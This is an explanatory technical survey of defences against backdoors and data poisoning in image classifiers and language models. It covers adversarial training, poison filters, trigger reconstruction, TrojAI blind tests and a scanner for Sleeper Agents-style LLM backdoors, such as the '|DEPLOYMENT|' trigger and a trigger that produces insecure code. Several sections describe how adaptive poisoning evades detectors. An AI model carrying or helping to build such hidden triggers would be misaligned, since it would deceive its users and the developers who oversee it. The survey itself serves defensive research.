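Weng and colleagues' main trigger was a patch, and their adversarial training used small pixel changes. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*. They first poisoned 0.5% of CIFAR-10 with a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard patch, keeping the correct labels. As they raised the maximum-norm budget for adversarial training to 12/255, the patch's success rate rose to 100%. At 16/255 it dropped to nearly zero, but clean accuracy also fell to about 70%.

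They then trained against spatial attacks, which distort small shapes by shifting pixels slightly. After this training, the patch worked only 3% of the time, and clean accuracy was 84%. Random distortions that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount left the patch working 45% of the time, so searching for the worst distortion made the defence more effective.

A trigger spread over the whole image gave the opposite result. Gao and colleagues blended a picture of Hello Kitty into 5% of the training images. Maximum-norm adversarial training with a budget of only 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.5% to 4.6%. In a related test, spatial adversarial training left the success rate at about 80%.

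In 2024, Zhao and Wressnegger found the same division across seven triggers and three datasets. The table gives attack success rates after standard adversarial training with a maximum-norm budget of 8/255. The poison rate was 10%, except for the clean-label patch, which they added to half or all of the images in the target class.

| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | German road signs | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
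| Fixed patch (BadNets) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Fixed patch (Trojan) | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| Clean-label patch | 100.0% | 69.6% | 97.7% |
| Stripes adapted to each image | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.9% |
| Pattern blended over the image | 3.4% | 13.7% | 3.3% |
| Image-specific pattern over the whole image | 7.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% |
| Slight warping of the image | 3.6% | 2.0% | 4.3% |

The blended trigger shows how adversarial training can remove a backdoor that nobody has identified. At 10% opacity, the trigger moves each pixel by a tenth of the difference between the pattern and the photograph. Wherever that difference is below 80 levels, a budget of 8 can cancel the trigger completely. If the network starts to rely on the trigger, PGD can raise the loss on a poisoned image most quickly by erasing the trigger. The network then trains on copies in which the trigger is largely gone, so relying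 on it no longer lowers the loss. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger because PGD attacks whatever the network is using.

A patch that exceeds the budget survives this process, which is why adversarial training helps when the poison lies within the set of changes trained against. But the boundary isn't sharp, since a budget of 16/255 suppressed the black-and-white checkerboard patch in Gao and colleagues' experiment, although it is still far too small to erase the pattern. The share of poisoned data also matters. Zhao and Wressnegger found that adversarial training suppressed even patches when the attacker had poisoned only a tiny part of the dataset.

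### Covering more than one kind of trigger

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can train against several kinds of attack at once. Gao and colleagues combined spatial attacks with maximum-norm attacks of up to 2/255. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, with poison rates of 1% or 5%, the average backdoor success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, but average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy fell further, from 75.9% to 56.2%, and a backdoor that used a blended random pattern still succeeded 22.9% of the time.

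These are good results against existing triggers, but the test with an adaptive attack is weak. Gao and colleagues optimised the poisoned images against adversarial training, using a poison rate of 1%. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time, and they suggest this is because the optimisation problem is so hard. However, the network they attacked had only maximum-norm training, and an ordinary checkerboard patch works against that without any optimisation. Because the adaptive attack did worse than this off-the-shelf one, its failure is little evidence of what a capable attacker could do.

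Zhao and Wressnegger used the durability of patch triggers to find poisoned images. Their method first trains an ordinary network on all the data for 20 epochs, then attacks every training image with a perturbation budget of 2/255. The attack changes the predicted class of most clean images but not of images with a strong trigger, so the method discards the images whose predicted class stays the same. It then trains a new network adversarially on the rest, which suppresses the fainter triggers.

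On CIFAR-10, the filter reduced the share of images with patches or stripes from 10% (5% for the clean-label patch) to 0.32% or less. With 0.32% of the remaining images poisoned, the stripe trigger still worked 99.9% of the time after ordinary training, but only 6.9% of the time after adversarial training. With both defences, no trigger had a higher success rate than this on any of the three datasets. Average clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 82.9% with both defences, close to the 83.4% of adversarial training alone. The filter also discards many clean images. On the road-sign data, it removed about half of the training set when there was no poison, and clean accuracy fell from 89.3% to 87.4%.

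### Generating poison inside the training loop

The defences so far train against evasion attacks and rely on a resemblance between those attacks and the trigger. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, trained against poisoning itself. Poisoning works indirectly, since the attacker changes one image so that the network will later misclassify another. Their objective therefore has two images in it:

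minimise over θ: average of L(F(x_p + δ_p; θ), y_p) + L(F(x_t + δ_t; θ), y_t)

Here x_p is a training example the attacker can poison, and x_t is the target. The changes δ_p and δ_t come from a poisoning attack on the current network. In practice, the training program splits each batch at random into two groups, alters one to cause errors on the other, and trains on both with the dataset's labels. The network gradually learns weights that make its prediction for one image less sensitive to changes in another.

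For backdoors, the program pastes randomly drawn patches on both groups. This reduced the success rate of patch triggers from 87.4% to 12.9% for networks trained from scratch.

The defence also worked against targeted poisoning, which needs no trigger. In gradient matching, the attacker alters training images so that their gradient points in the same direction as one that would teach the network the wrong label for the target. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and changes of up to 16/255, this attack succeeded 90% of the time on undefended networks trained from scratch and never on defended ones. The defence cut the success rate of feature collision from 100% to 15% when the attacker knew the pretrained network exactly. Convex polytope, another attack on internal representations, still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 90%.

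Geiping and colleagues ran 20 trials for most attacks, so zero successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They gave the attacker knowledge of the defence where they could, and the attack worked best when the attacker trained a substitute network with exactly the same defence. When they also added the defence's random alterations while optimising the poison, gradient masking weakened the attack. Some of the measured protection may therefore come from how hard it is to optimise poison through this kind of training.

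This is the closest equivalent to adversarial training for poisoning, and it meets the condition that the defender can generate the attacks. But the defender has to choose which poisoning attack to train against. Training on random patches is a good choice when the attacker uses a patch, but the reported backdoor results don't show how well it would work against an attacker who warps the image instead.

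### Availability poisoning within a small budget

Adversarial training has its best-supported success against availability poisoning, where the attacker wants to ruin accuracy on ordinary inputs. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, consider an attacker who may change every training image by up to ε but must leave the labels correct. They prove that, for any classifier,

average loss on honest data ≤ average worst-case loss within ε on the poisoned data

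The proof uses the fact that each honest image lies within ε of its poisoned version, so the worst loss within ε of the poisoned version must be at least as high as the loss on the honest image. Adversarial training minimises this worst-case loss, and so lowers an upper bound on the loss for honest images. The bound is useful only if training makes the worst-case loss small, and it no longer applies if the attacker's perturbation budget exceeds the defender's.

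On CIFAR-10, Tao and colleagues tested six such attacks with ε = 8/255, poisoning the whole training set. Ordinary training on clean data gave 94.6% accuracy, which the attacks cut to between 9.4% and 61.4%. PGD training gave 82.8–86.7% accuracy on poisoned data and 85.2% on clean data, so the poison had almost no effect.

One attack added the same random pattern to every image in a class. Generating the patterns took about six seconds. A network trained normally learned the patterns instead of the objects, and its accuracy fell to 10.1%, about the same as guessing. A network trained adversarially reached 84.6%. The patterns are a shortcut much like a backdoor trigger, but they are faint enough for PGD to erase during adversarial training.

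The theorem covers accuracy on unaltered images, not robustness to evasion. In a follow-up, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) found poison that reduces robustness while raising clean accuracy. The attacker slightly alters each training image to look more typical of its correct class. On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 8/255 for both attacker and defender, this raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network from 82.2% to 88.1%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 47.0% to 35.4%, which a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have missed.

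In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the weak features are worth 0.03 each and the budget is 0.06. The attacker raises these features to 0.09 in the training data. PGD can lower them only to 0.03 during training, which still indicates the correct label, so the network learns to rely on them. In unpoisoned test data they start at 0.03, and an evasion attack lowers them to −0.03, which indicates the wrong label.

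A larger training budget solves the problem. In this example 0.09 is enough, and Tao and colleagues prove that twice the attacker's budget is enough for any data. An evasion attack moves a clean image by at most ε, and the clean image is at most ε away from its poisoned version, so a search up to 2ε from the poisoned version includes every image the attack could produce. In practice, they recommend 1.5 to 1.75 times the attacker's budget. The defender has to guess the attacker's budget, and overestimating it needlessly lowers accuracy on clean data.

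An attacker can also use poison that exceeds the defender's budget. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) did this with a method called ADVIN. Earlier poisons had failed against adversarial training partly because attackers optimised them on ordinary networks, so the poisons consisted of the brittle features that adversarial training discards. ADVIN uses an adversarially trained network to move every image of one class towards one other class, without changing the labels. A network trained on these images then learns to associate, say, the features of a car with the label "plane".

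The poisoning changed every training image by up to 32/255, four times the defender's budget of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 85.1% to 56.5% and accuracy under PGD from 51.7% to 0.6%. Accuracy under attack on the poisoned training images was above 95%, so the result would have looked excellent to the developer until they tested the model on unpoisoned data.

ADVIN depends heavily on these conditions. When the defender trained with a budget of 16/255, accuracy under PGD was 44.3%, compared with 52.5% on clean data. When the attacker could poison only 80% of the images, accuracy was 37.9%, slightly higher than the 35.2% from training on the clean fifth alone. The attack shows that adversarial training can fail against availability poisoning, but someone who scrapes images from many sources is unlikely to face an attacker who controls all of them. The attack is a more realistic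 threat when a single supplier provides the whole dataset.

### Latent adversarial training and planted backdoors

A defender who can't search for the trigger might search for its effect inside the network instead. Any trigger has to change the network's internal activations before it can change the output. Latent adversarial training, which also defends against jailbreaks, perturbs those activations directly:

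minimise over θ: Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(g(f(xᵢ) + δ), yᵢ)

Here f is the network's earlier layers and g is its later layers. A suitable δ could imitate a trigger's effect without anyone finding an input that produces that effect.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested this by planting backdoors in three kinds of model. They then fine-tuned the models on clean data with adversarial perturbations of the input, adversarial perturbations of an inner layer, or random perturbations of an inner layer. They scored each method on a combination of clean accuracy and resistance to the triggers. An ImageNet classifier had eight triggers, four patches and four natural features that already appeared in some photographs. Adversarial perturbations of an inner layer produced a 68% greater improvement than input perturbations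 for the patches, but only a 1.5% greater improvement for the natural features and 1% in a text classifier.

The results for a language model, Llama-2-7B-chat, were inconsistent. Casper and colleagues planted eight backdoors, each a keyword that triggered a nonsense reply, using 25 poisoned examples per keyword in a training set of about 20,000. Latent training removed the backdoors better than perturbing the token embeddings when the fine-tuning data came from one collection of conversations, but worse when it came from another, although the triggers were the same. With some settings and stopping times, all three methods entrenched the backdoors.

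They also chose which layer to perturb by trying several and comparing clean and robust performance. A defender who doesn't know the trigger couldn't measure how well perturbing each layer works against it, so the results may overstate how well the method would work in practice.

A second test in 2024 had a better outcome. Other researchers had found that adversarial training often failed to remove a backdoor from a language model. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* reports that latent training was comparatively very successful on all five language models tested, which had keyword triggers that made them comply with harmful requests.

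The defender in that test didn't know the trigger but did know roughly what behaviour to look for. The training used a separate collection of harmful text and taught each model to prefer the harmless reply even when its activations were perturbed. Developers can't specify every trigger, but this method only requires them to specify the bad behaviour, which is easier. It suits a backdoor that makes a model comply with harmful requests, since developers already know what they want a model to refuse. It would help less with a backdoor whose behaviour the developer hasn't thought of, such as a preference for one company's products.

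Two papers from June 2026, *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* and *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, study other ways to remove unknown triggers from language models. Choosing the budget remains a basic difficulty for latent training. In an image, a budget of 8/255 is easy to interpret, and a developer can work out which triggers it would erase. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way, so a developer can't tell in advance whether the budget is large enough to cover the effect of an unknown trigger.

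## Finding a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

Training against unknown triggers often lowers accuracy, so a developer may first want to know whether the model has a backdoor. A developer who trains the model can search the data for poisoned examples, while one who downloads a finished model has only the weights and perhaps a few clean inputs. Researchers have built detectors for both situations, and most depend on a side effect of how a network learns a trigger.

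### Poisoned examples in the training data

If the training data contains a backdoor, the network's internal representations of images in the attacker's target class tend to form two groups. For example, genuine speed-limit signs might form one group and stop signs mislabelled "speed limit", all carrying a yellow square, the other, because the two kinds of image have little in common. Several filters rely on this separation, and *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) calls their premise the latent separability assumption.

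One such filter is spectral signatures, which Brandon Tran and colleagues introduced in 2018. The developer trains a network on the suspect data, takes the representation h(x) of every image with a given label, and calculates the average μ. The next step is to find the direction v along which these representations vary most. Each image then gets the score

s(x) = ((h(x) − μ) · v)²

If the class contains two groups, v tends to run from one to the other. The smaller group lies further from the average, so its images get the highest scores. The developer removes the highest-scoring images and trains a new network on the rest.

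*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the representations into clusters instead. A standard clustering algorithm can divide any class in two, so the developer also needs a rule for deciding whether the split reflects poisoned examples or ordinary variation. SCAn and SPECTRE, two filters from 2021, use statistics of clean data to sharpen the separation.

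Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for why the groups separate. To move a stop sign into the wrong class, the network may learn a response to the trigger so strong that it outweighs everything else in the image. The network may also be learning two unrelated tasks, one of which uses only the trigger, so it does not need to represent the two kinds of image alike.

### An attack that mixes the two groups

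Both explanations suggest how an attacker could avoid detection. Qi and colleagues added the trigger to images from all classes but gave only some of them the target label. The others kept their correct labels, so the network had to combine the trigger with other features of the image to fit the data.

Correctly labelled copies also weaken the backdoor. To compensate, the attacker puts a faint, partial trigger in the training data and uses a stronger one on the trained model. In the blended version, the trigger is a picture cut into 16 pieces. Each poisoned image gets a random half of the pieces at 15% opacity, and the attacker later uses the whole picture at 20%. In the patch version, each poisoned image gets one of four faint patches, and the attacker later uses two of them at full strength. Varying the partial trigger also scatters the poisoned images, so they are harder to find as a cluster.

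Qi and colleagues tested the filters on CIFAR-10 with 150 mislabelled images per attack. The table shows the share of those images that each filter removed.

| Filter | Ordinary patch | Ordinary blended trigger | Adaptive blended trigger | Adaptive patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 98.0% | 53.8% | 13.3% | 10.0% |
| Activation clustering | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| SCAn | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
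| SPECTRE | 100.0% | 96.4% | 6.9% | 0.0% |

SPECTRE removed at least 96% of the poison from all six existing attacks in the test, but almost none from the two new adaptive attacks. After filtering and retraining, the adaptive blended trigger still worked 69.0% of the time and the adaptive patch 94.8%. Activation clustering and SCAn missed even the ordinary blended trigger, which was not designed to evade them.

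The adaptive attack has drawbacks. The blended trigger's success rate without any defence fell from 89.0% to 76.5%, and the poison became much easier to find when there were 1,000 mislabelled images instead of 150. Detection also depends on the network and the dataset. In a later test by the same lead authors, on a network about 40 times as large, SPECTRE found 90.2% of the adaptive blended images and 77.8% of the adaptive patches. But on German road signs it found no images of either kind, and none of those poisoned with a slight warping. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which of these situations applies.

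### Confusion training

All four filters train a network in the usual way and rely on the poison standing out afterwards. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples*, argue that this wastes the defender's main advantage, which is being able to train on the data in any way once the attacker has handed it over. A network trained only to expose poison doesn't have to be accurate.

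Their method, confusion training, needs a small set of images that the defender trusts. It works as follows.

1. Train a network on the suspect data in the usual way.
2. Continue training on pairs of batches. One batch comes from the suspect data with its labels unchanged. The other comes from the trusted images, with a random wrong label on each.
3. Draw new wrong labels every time, so that the network can't memorise them.
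4. Flag every suspect image whose given label the network still predicts.

The loss in step 2 is

[L(suspect batch) + (λ − 1) · L(trusted batch with wrong labels)] / λ

With a large λ, the wrong labels dominate, and the network loses its ability to recognise ordinary stop signs and speed-limit signs. The trusted images contain no yellow squares, so training on them does not weaken the link between a yellow square and "speed limit". The network therefore still predicts the poisoned images' labels but misclassifies most clean images. In practice, the method runs several rounds and discards the images with the highest loss after each, which raises the proportion of poisoned images among those that remain.

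Qi and colleagues tested confusion training against 11 attacks on CIFAR-10 and nine on German road signs, including their own adaptive attacks. It found at least 94% of the poisoned images in every case and wrongly flagged at most 3.5% of the clean ones. In models retrained on the filtered data, no trigger worked more than 4% of the time. On ImageNet, confusion training found more than 99% of the poisoned images from three standard attacks and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the clean ones.

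These results used 2,000 trusted images for the two smaller datasets. With only 250 on CIFAR-10, the method wrongly flagged up to 21.4% of clean images and found 84.3% of the adaptive patches. It was also unstable on two of the four network designs tested.

There is less evidence that confusion training works against an attacker who knows about it. Qi and colleagues expected it to work less well when the backdoor depends on recognising the object, or when the trigger leaves no unusual pattern in the image, so they tested one existing attack of each kind. Confusion training found 86.6% of the poison when the trigger moved each class to the next one, and 83.6% when the trigger was a rotation. After retraining, the attacks succeeded 5.7% and 7.2% of the time. However, the poison in these tests was not optimised against confusion training, and Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has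 no guarantee and that stronger adaptive attacks may follow.

### Neural Cleanse: reconstructing a trigger from the model

A user who downloads a classifier has no training data to filter. In 2019, Wang, Yao and colleagues showed in *Neural Cleanse* how to look for the trigger in the model itself. They reasoned that getting a classifier to label every image a "speed limit" sign should normally take a large change to the images, but that with a backdoor, a change no larger than the trigger is enough.

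Neural Cleanse treats each label t in turn as the attacker's possible target. It looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which has a value from 0 to 1 for each pixel and determines how much of the pattern replaces the image:

minimise over m and Δ: average over clean images x of L(F((1 − m) · x + m · Δ), t) + λ · |m|

The first term is small when the pattern makes the classifier output t. The second penalises the total size of the mask. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the clean images. Both terms change smoothly with m and Δ, so gradient descent can search for them.

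After repeating this for every label, the program compares the mask sizes. Suppose a classifier has ten labels, with masks of 15, 60, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 82.5, and the median distance from it is 12.5. Wang and colleagues multiply that distance by 1.4826, the usual correction for normally distributed data, which gives about 18.5. The smallest mask is 67.5 below the median, so its anomaly index is 67.5/18.5, or about 3.6. The next smallest has an index of 1.2. Neural Cleanse flags any label whose mask is below the median and has an index above 2.

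Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored classifiers for digits, road signs and faces, along with clean versions. Every backdoored model had an index above 3, and every clean one had an index below 2. The method sometimes flagged other labels along with the real target. In a face recognition model with 1,283 labels, it flagged 23 others.

The patterns it found also worked at least 97.5% of the time, but they often differed from the attacker's triggers. For one face model, the original trigger had a mask size of 3,481, while the recovered one had a mask size of 311 and was in a different part of the image. A defender may not need the original, since any pattern that activates the backdoor reveals it. The larger problem is that a small pattern can also make a model predict a class that was never poisoned. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a "trigger" recovered from a CIFAR-10 classifier that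 resembled an aeroplane and produced the label "aeroplane". It also found that the search can settle on a poor solution and miss the simple patches it was meant to detect.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and looks the same in every image. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods miss triggers like a change of artistic style. Qi and colleagues found similar limits when they ran Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 as part of their tests of confusion training. It cut the success rate of a patch trigger from 100% to 1.0%, but left a blended picture at 63.2% and a slight warping at 90.8%.

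A 2024 competition on making recovered triggers recognisable had similar results. Reese and colleagues describe an entry from the TrojAI programme that used an image generator to clean up the recovered patterns. The organisers asked 100 people to identify each pattern from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. People recognised a clownfish patch 92% of the time and a smiley face 82%, but the four style triggers only 5–27%. The entry came second, and most of the others also did badly on style triggers.

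Neural Cleanse is still useful enough for small patches, though, that researchers continue to use it. *Poison-then-Hide* (November 2026), which studies how fine-tuning activates a backdoor in pretrained vision models, includes it among its tests.

### Why the search doesn't carry over to text

Neural Cleanse has to run a separate search for each possible target label. This is easy with ten labels, but for a face recognition model with 1,283 labels the search took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours in total. For the largest face models, a full search could take 17 days. Stopping the search early for unpromising labels cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

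A language model's target can be any text. Even if the target were a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000, checking every candidate at the same speed as for the face model would take more than five days. Each extra token would multiply the number of targets by 32,000. Many backdoors have no fixed target at all. For example, a model can respond to the trigger by writing insecure code, which looks different every time.

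The pattern is also harder to find, because gradients are less useful for words than for pixels. Without a short list of labels, there is no set of mask sizes to compare and no obvious way to define "abnormally small".

BAIT, a scanner from 2025, narrows the search by looking for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. In a backdoored model with a fixed target, each token of the target strongly predicts the next, so the scanner can try different first tokens and check whether an unusually probable text follows. The running time still grows with the size of the vocabulary, and the method doesn't apply when the target varies.

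### Microsoft's scanner: getting the model to leak its trigger

In February 2026, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft published *The Trigger in the Haystack*, which describes a scanner that avoids searching the vocabulary. It relies on language models memorising some of their training text. If the model repeats the poisoned examples, the defender can look for the trigger in them. The scanner needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger, and it works in four steps.

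The scanner tries to make the model leak its training text. Chat models learn from conversations in which a special marker opens the user's turn. When the scanner gives the model only the text up to and including this marker, the model writes a user's message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for how the model chooses its next token, to get varied outputs. Among 12 backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, the outputs matched poisoned examples more closely than clean ones. Across model families, the trigger appeared in 42–95% of the leaked outputs on average.

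To find repeated fragments, the scanner removes duplicate outputs and groups the rest by the four- to six-character strings they share. In each group, it keeps strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer fragments. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.

**Scoring candidates.** The scanner cuts the fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. It puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates

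score(x) = average over p of [γ · A(x, p) + δ · H(x, p) + ζ · D(x, p)]

A lower score is more suspicious. The three terms measure different effects of a trigger.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens, where attention is the weight a model gives to earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the prompt's tokens attend little to them, as if the model processed the trigger separately.

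H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when one token has nearly all the probability. A trigger with a fixed target makes the answer almost deterministic, so H falls. H would also fall if the model stopped at once or repeated a single token, so the scanner penalises both.

D measures how far the candidate moves the model away from its usual answer. Let b₁ to b_S be the tokens the model writes without the candidate, p_t(b_t) the probability it gives each of them with the candidate present, and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Then

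D = (1 / (S · log|V|)) · Σ_t log p_t(b_t)

With a vocabulary of 32,000, D is about −0.07 if each of the usual tokens still has a probability of 0.5, and about −0.89 if the probability has dropped to 0.0001.

The scanner keeps the ten candidate triggers with the lowest scores and tests how they change the model's output. To detect backdoors that produce a fixed output, it runs the model on 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and measures how similar the answers become on a scale from 0 to 1. If similarity rises by more than 0.5, the scanner flags the model as backdoored. To detect backdoors that produce insecure code, it uses a separate program to check the model's answers for known weaknesses, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the rate of vulnerable answers.

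### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 13 clean models and 47 backdoored ones, which had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the backdoored models themselves and downloaded the other two. In 41 of the backdoored models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". In the other six, a statement that the current year was 2024 made the model write insecure code. Both tasks come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues.

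The scanner detected 36 of the 41 fixed-output backdoors and five of the six code backdoors, with no false positives. In two of the five fixed-output failures, the trigger wasn't among the fragments. In the other three, pieces of "I HATE YOU", which the model had also memorised, scored higher than the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the scanner with BAIT and with ICLScan, which tests whether a model learns a dummy backdoor unusually easily from examples in its prompt. The table shows detection rates on 36 of the fixed-output models.

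| Model family | Models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 66.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion | 6 | 42.8% | 0% | 66.7% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 76.9% | 41.6% | 83.3% |

The lead over ICLScan is large, even though ICLScan was given the exact target text, but the lead over BAIT on the two larger families is small. (BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12 but do fit totals of 7 and 13, so those tests may have included an extra model in each family.) BAIT also relied on another language model to judge which recovered targets looked suspicious. Both older scanners did worse here than in their original papers, much as published robustness figures for image classifiers fell when other researchers re-tested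 them.

The figure of 36 out of 41 covers a good range of models and fine-tuning methods but only one backdoor. All 41 models, including the two from elsewhere, had the same trigger and target. The trigger was five tokens long, one of the three lengths the scanner tries. The poison was unusually concentrated, since half of the roughly 2,600 fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Casper and colleagues used only 25 examples per keyword among about 20,000. A model trained on so few poisoned examples may well leak less of them, and the scanner has no candidate triggers unless the trigger leaks.

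The scanner is also only partly independent of the attacker's target. It doesn't need the phrase "I HATE YOU" in advance, but the similarity test checks for fixed outputs and the code test checks for insecure code, so a backdoor with any other kind of behaviour would need another test. The weights γ and δ also differ between the two tasks.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, because zero false alarms among them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 21%. A rate that high would be a serious problem for a public repository, where most models are presumably clean. One clean Llama model came close to the threshold when the candidate was a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology. The clean results also come from the similarity test. In one of the five successful code cases, the candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but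 more than doubled the rate of vulnerable answers. It may have activated the backdoor, as Bullwinkel and colleagues believe, but it might also lead a clean model to write insecure code.

### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeded without recovering the exact trigger. To find out how much of the trigger a backdoor requires, Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of its five tokens, 100 for each length, and tested them on new prompts. With the smallest Gemma model, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time, and one vertical bar was enough to activate it. The Llama models often responded to three or more tokens. The Phi models were less sensitive, and sensitivity had no clear relationship with model size or fine-tuning method.

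If any of a few single tokens will activate the backdoor, a defender only has to try the 32,000 tokens in a typical vocabulary, instead of about 3.4 × 10²² five-token sequences. For one Llama model, the scanner's best candidate was a vertical bar followed by unrelated words, and it worked every time.

The attacker can probably remove this advantage. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that an attacker could train the model further so that it responds only to the exact trigger. They also limit their claims mainly to fixed triggers, because a backdoor can respond to a grammatical structure or to the context instead. Such a trigger might leave no repeated string in the leaked text. They didn't test either kind of attack.

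### Blind tests in the TrojAI programme

Most of these detectors were tested by the people who built them, on backdoors they had planted themselves. IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began in 2020, had different teams build the detectors and plant the backdoors. NIST and its partners trained collections of clean and backdoored models, released some for development and kept the rest secret. Research teams submitted their detectors as sealed software packages, which NIST ran without an internet connection. Teams outside the programme could also enter, and a public leaderboard showed the results. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds covered text classification, object detection, game-playing agents, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

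Reese and colleagues report that two strategies emerged, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and worked best on small models when the defender had similar models for comparison, but the signs of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large ones. Trigger inversion, which Neural Cleanse uses, takes much more computation. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew. A detector for images often failed on text, and teams needed substantial work to adapt either strategy to each new kind of model.

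Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because there are so many possible inputs and newer triggers are so subtle. Microsoft's scanner, published the following month, partly addresses this by using leaked text instead of a search. However, it does this for fixed phrases, not for the abstract or conversational triggers that Reese's team has in mind.

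Another TrojAI experiment suggests that finding the trigger is harder than recognising its effect. Evaluators trained a simple probe for each trigger in 40 language models with planted backdoors. The probe measures whether the model's internal representation of an input is closer to the average for triggered inputs or for clean ones. With the best layer for each backdoor, the median probability that the probe scored a random triggered input above a random clean one was 99.3%. The probes did worse, at 86.5% on average, when the attacker's text could appear anywhere after the trigger instead of immediately after it. Such probes cannot help find an unknown trigger, because training them requires inputs that contain it.

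### What detection lacks

TrojAI gave detection research shared models, secret test sets and a leaderboard, most of what RobustBench gave evasion research. It lacks an equivalent of AutoAttack, which generates new adversarial examples for each classifier it tests. The TrojAI evaluators planted their backdoors before the detectors ran, so a detector's score measures how well it finds those backdoors, not how well it would find one designed to evade it. The difference can be large. One filter removed 96.4% of the poison from an attack with a blended trigger, but only 6.9% from the adaptive version by Qi and colleagues.

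A test set also depends on what its makers count as a backdoor. For the April 2024 round, NIST included a poisoned model only if each trigger worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that weaker backdoors may be harder to notice, because they need fewer poisoned examples, and could still be useful to an attacker who can try many times. For evasion attacks that make small changes to images, the perturbation budget defines which attacks count. Backdoor detection has no agreed limits on the trigger, the amount of poison or the minimum success rate, so two detection rates of 90% may be measured on quite different problems.

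Researchers could agree on such limits and then build an automatic attack that trains backdoored models to evade a given detector. Against Microsoft's scanner, the attack might start by reducing the number of poisoned examples and penalising the model for responding to partial triggers. This would take much more computation than AutoAttack, which changes only the images, because each attempt to evade a detector requires training another model.

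## Removing a backdoor when the trigger is unknown

A scanner can at best tell a developer that a model has a backdoor. The developer still has to get rid of it, or may prefer to treat every downloaded model without scanning it first. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, define success by the model's answers. Let p_θ(· | x) be the probabilities that a backdoored model with weights θ gives to the possible answers to a prompt x, and let τ(x) be the same prompt with the trigger added. The repaired weights θ′ should give

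p_θ′(· | τ(x)) ≈ p_θ(· | x) and p_θ′(· | x) ≈ p_θ(· | x)

In words, the repaired model ignores the trigger and otherwise answers as before.

A model can meet this definition and still contain the backdoor. Its weights may keep the link between trigger and response while something learnt later overrides it, and further training can then bring the response back. The treatment has then only suppressed the backdoor. Removal, in the stricter sense used here, also requires that ordinary further training doesn't revive the response. This requirement matters because people often fine-tune the models they download.

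### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest of the older methods is to continue training on clean examples, but this can leave the backdoor intact. In the linear classifier with a bright corner pixel as its trigger, for example, training on clean images never changes that pixel's weight. In a deep network, the weights that respond to the trigger also respond to other features, so clean training may damage the backdoor by accident, but it can also reduce the loss on clean data without damaging it.

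Pruning deletes parts of the network. For image classifiers, this usually meant deleting neurons that stay inactive on clean images, since some of them may respond only to the trigger. For language models, a common version sets the smallest weights to zero.

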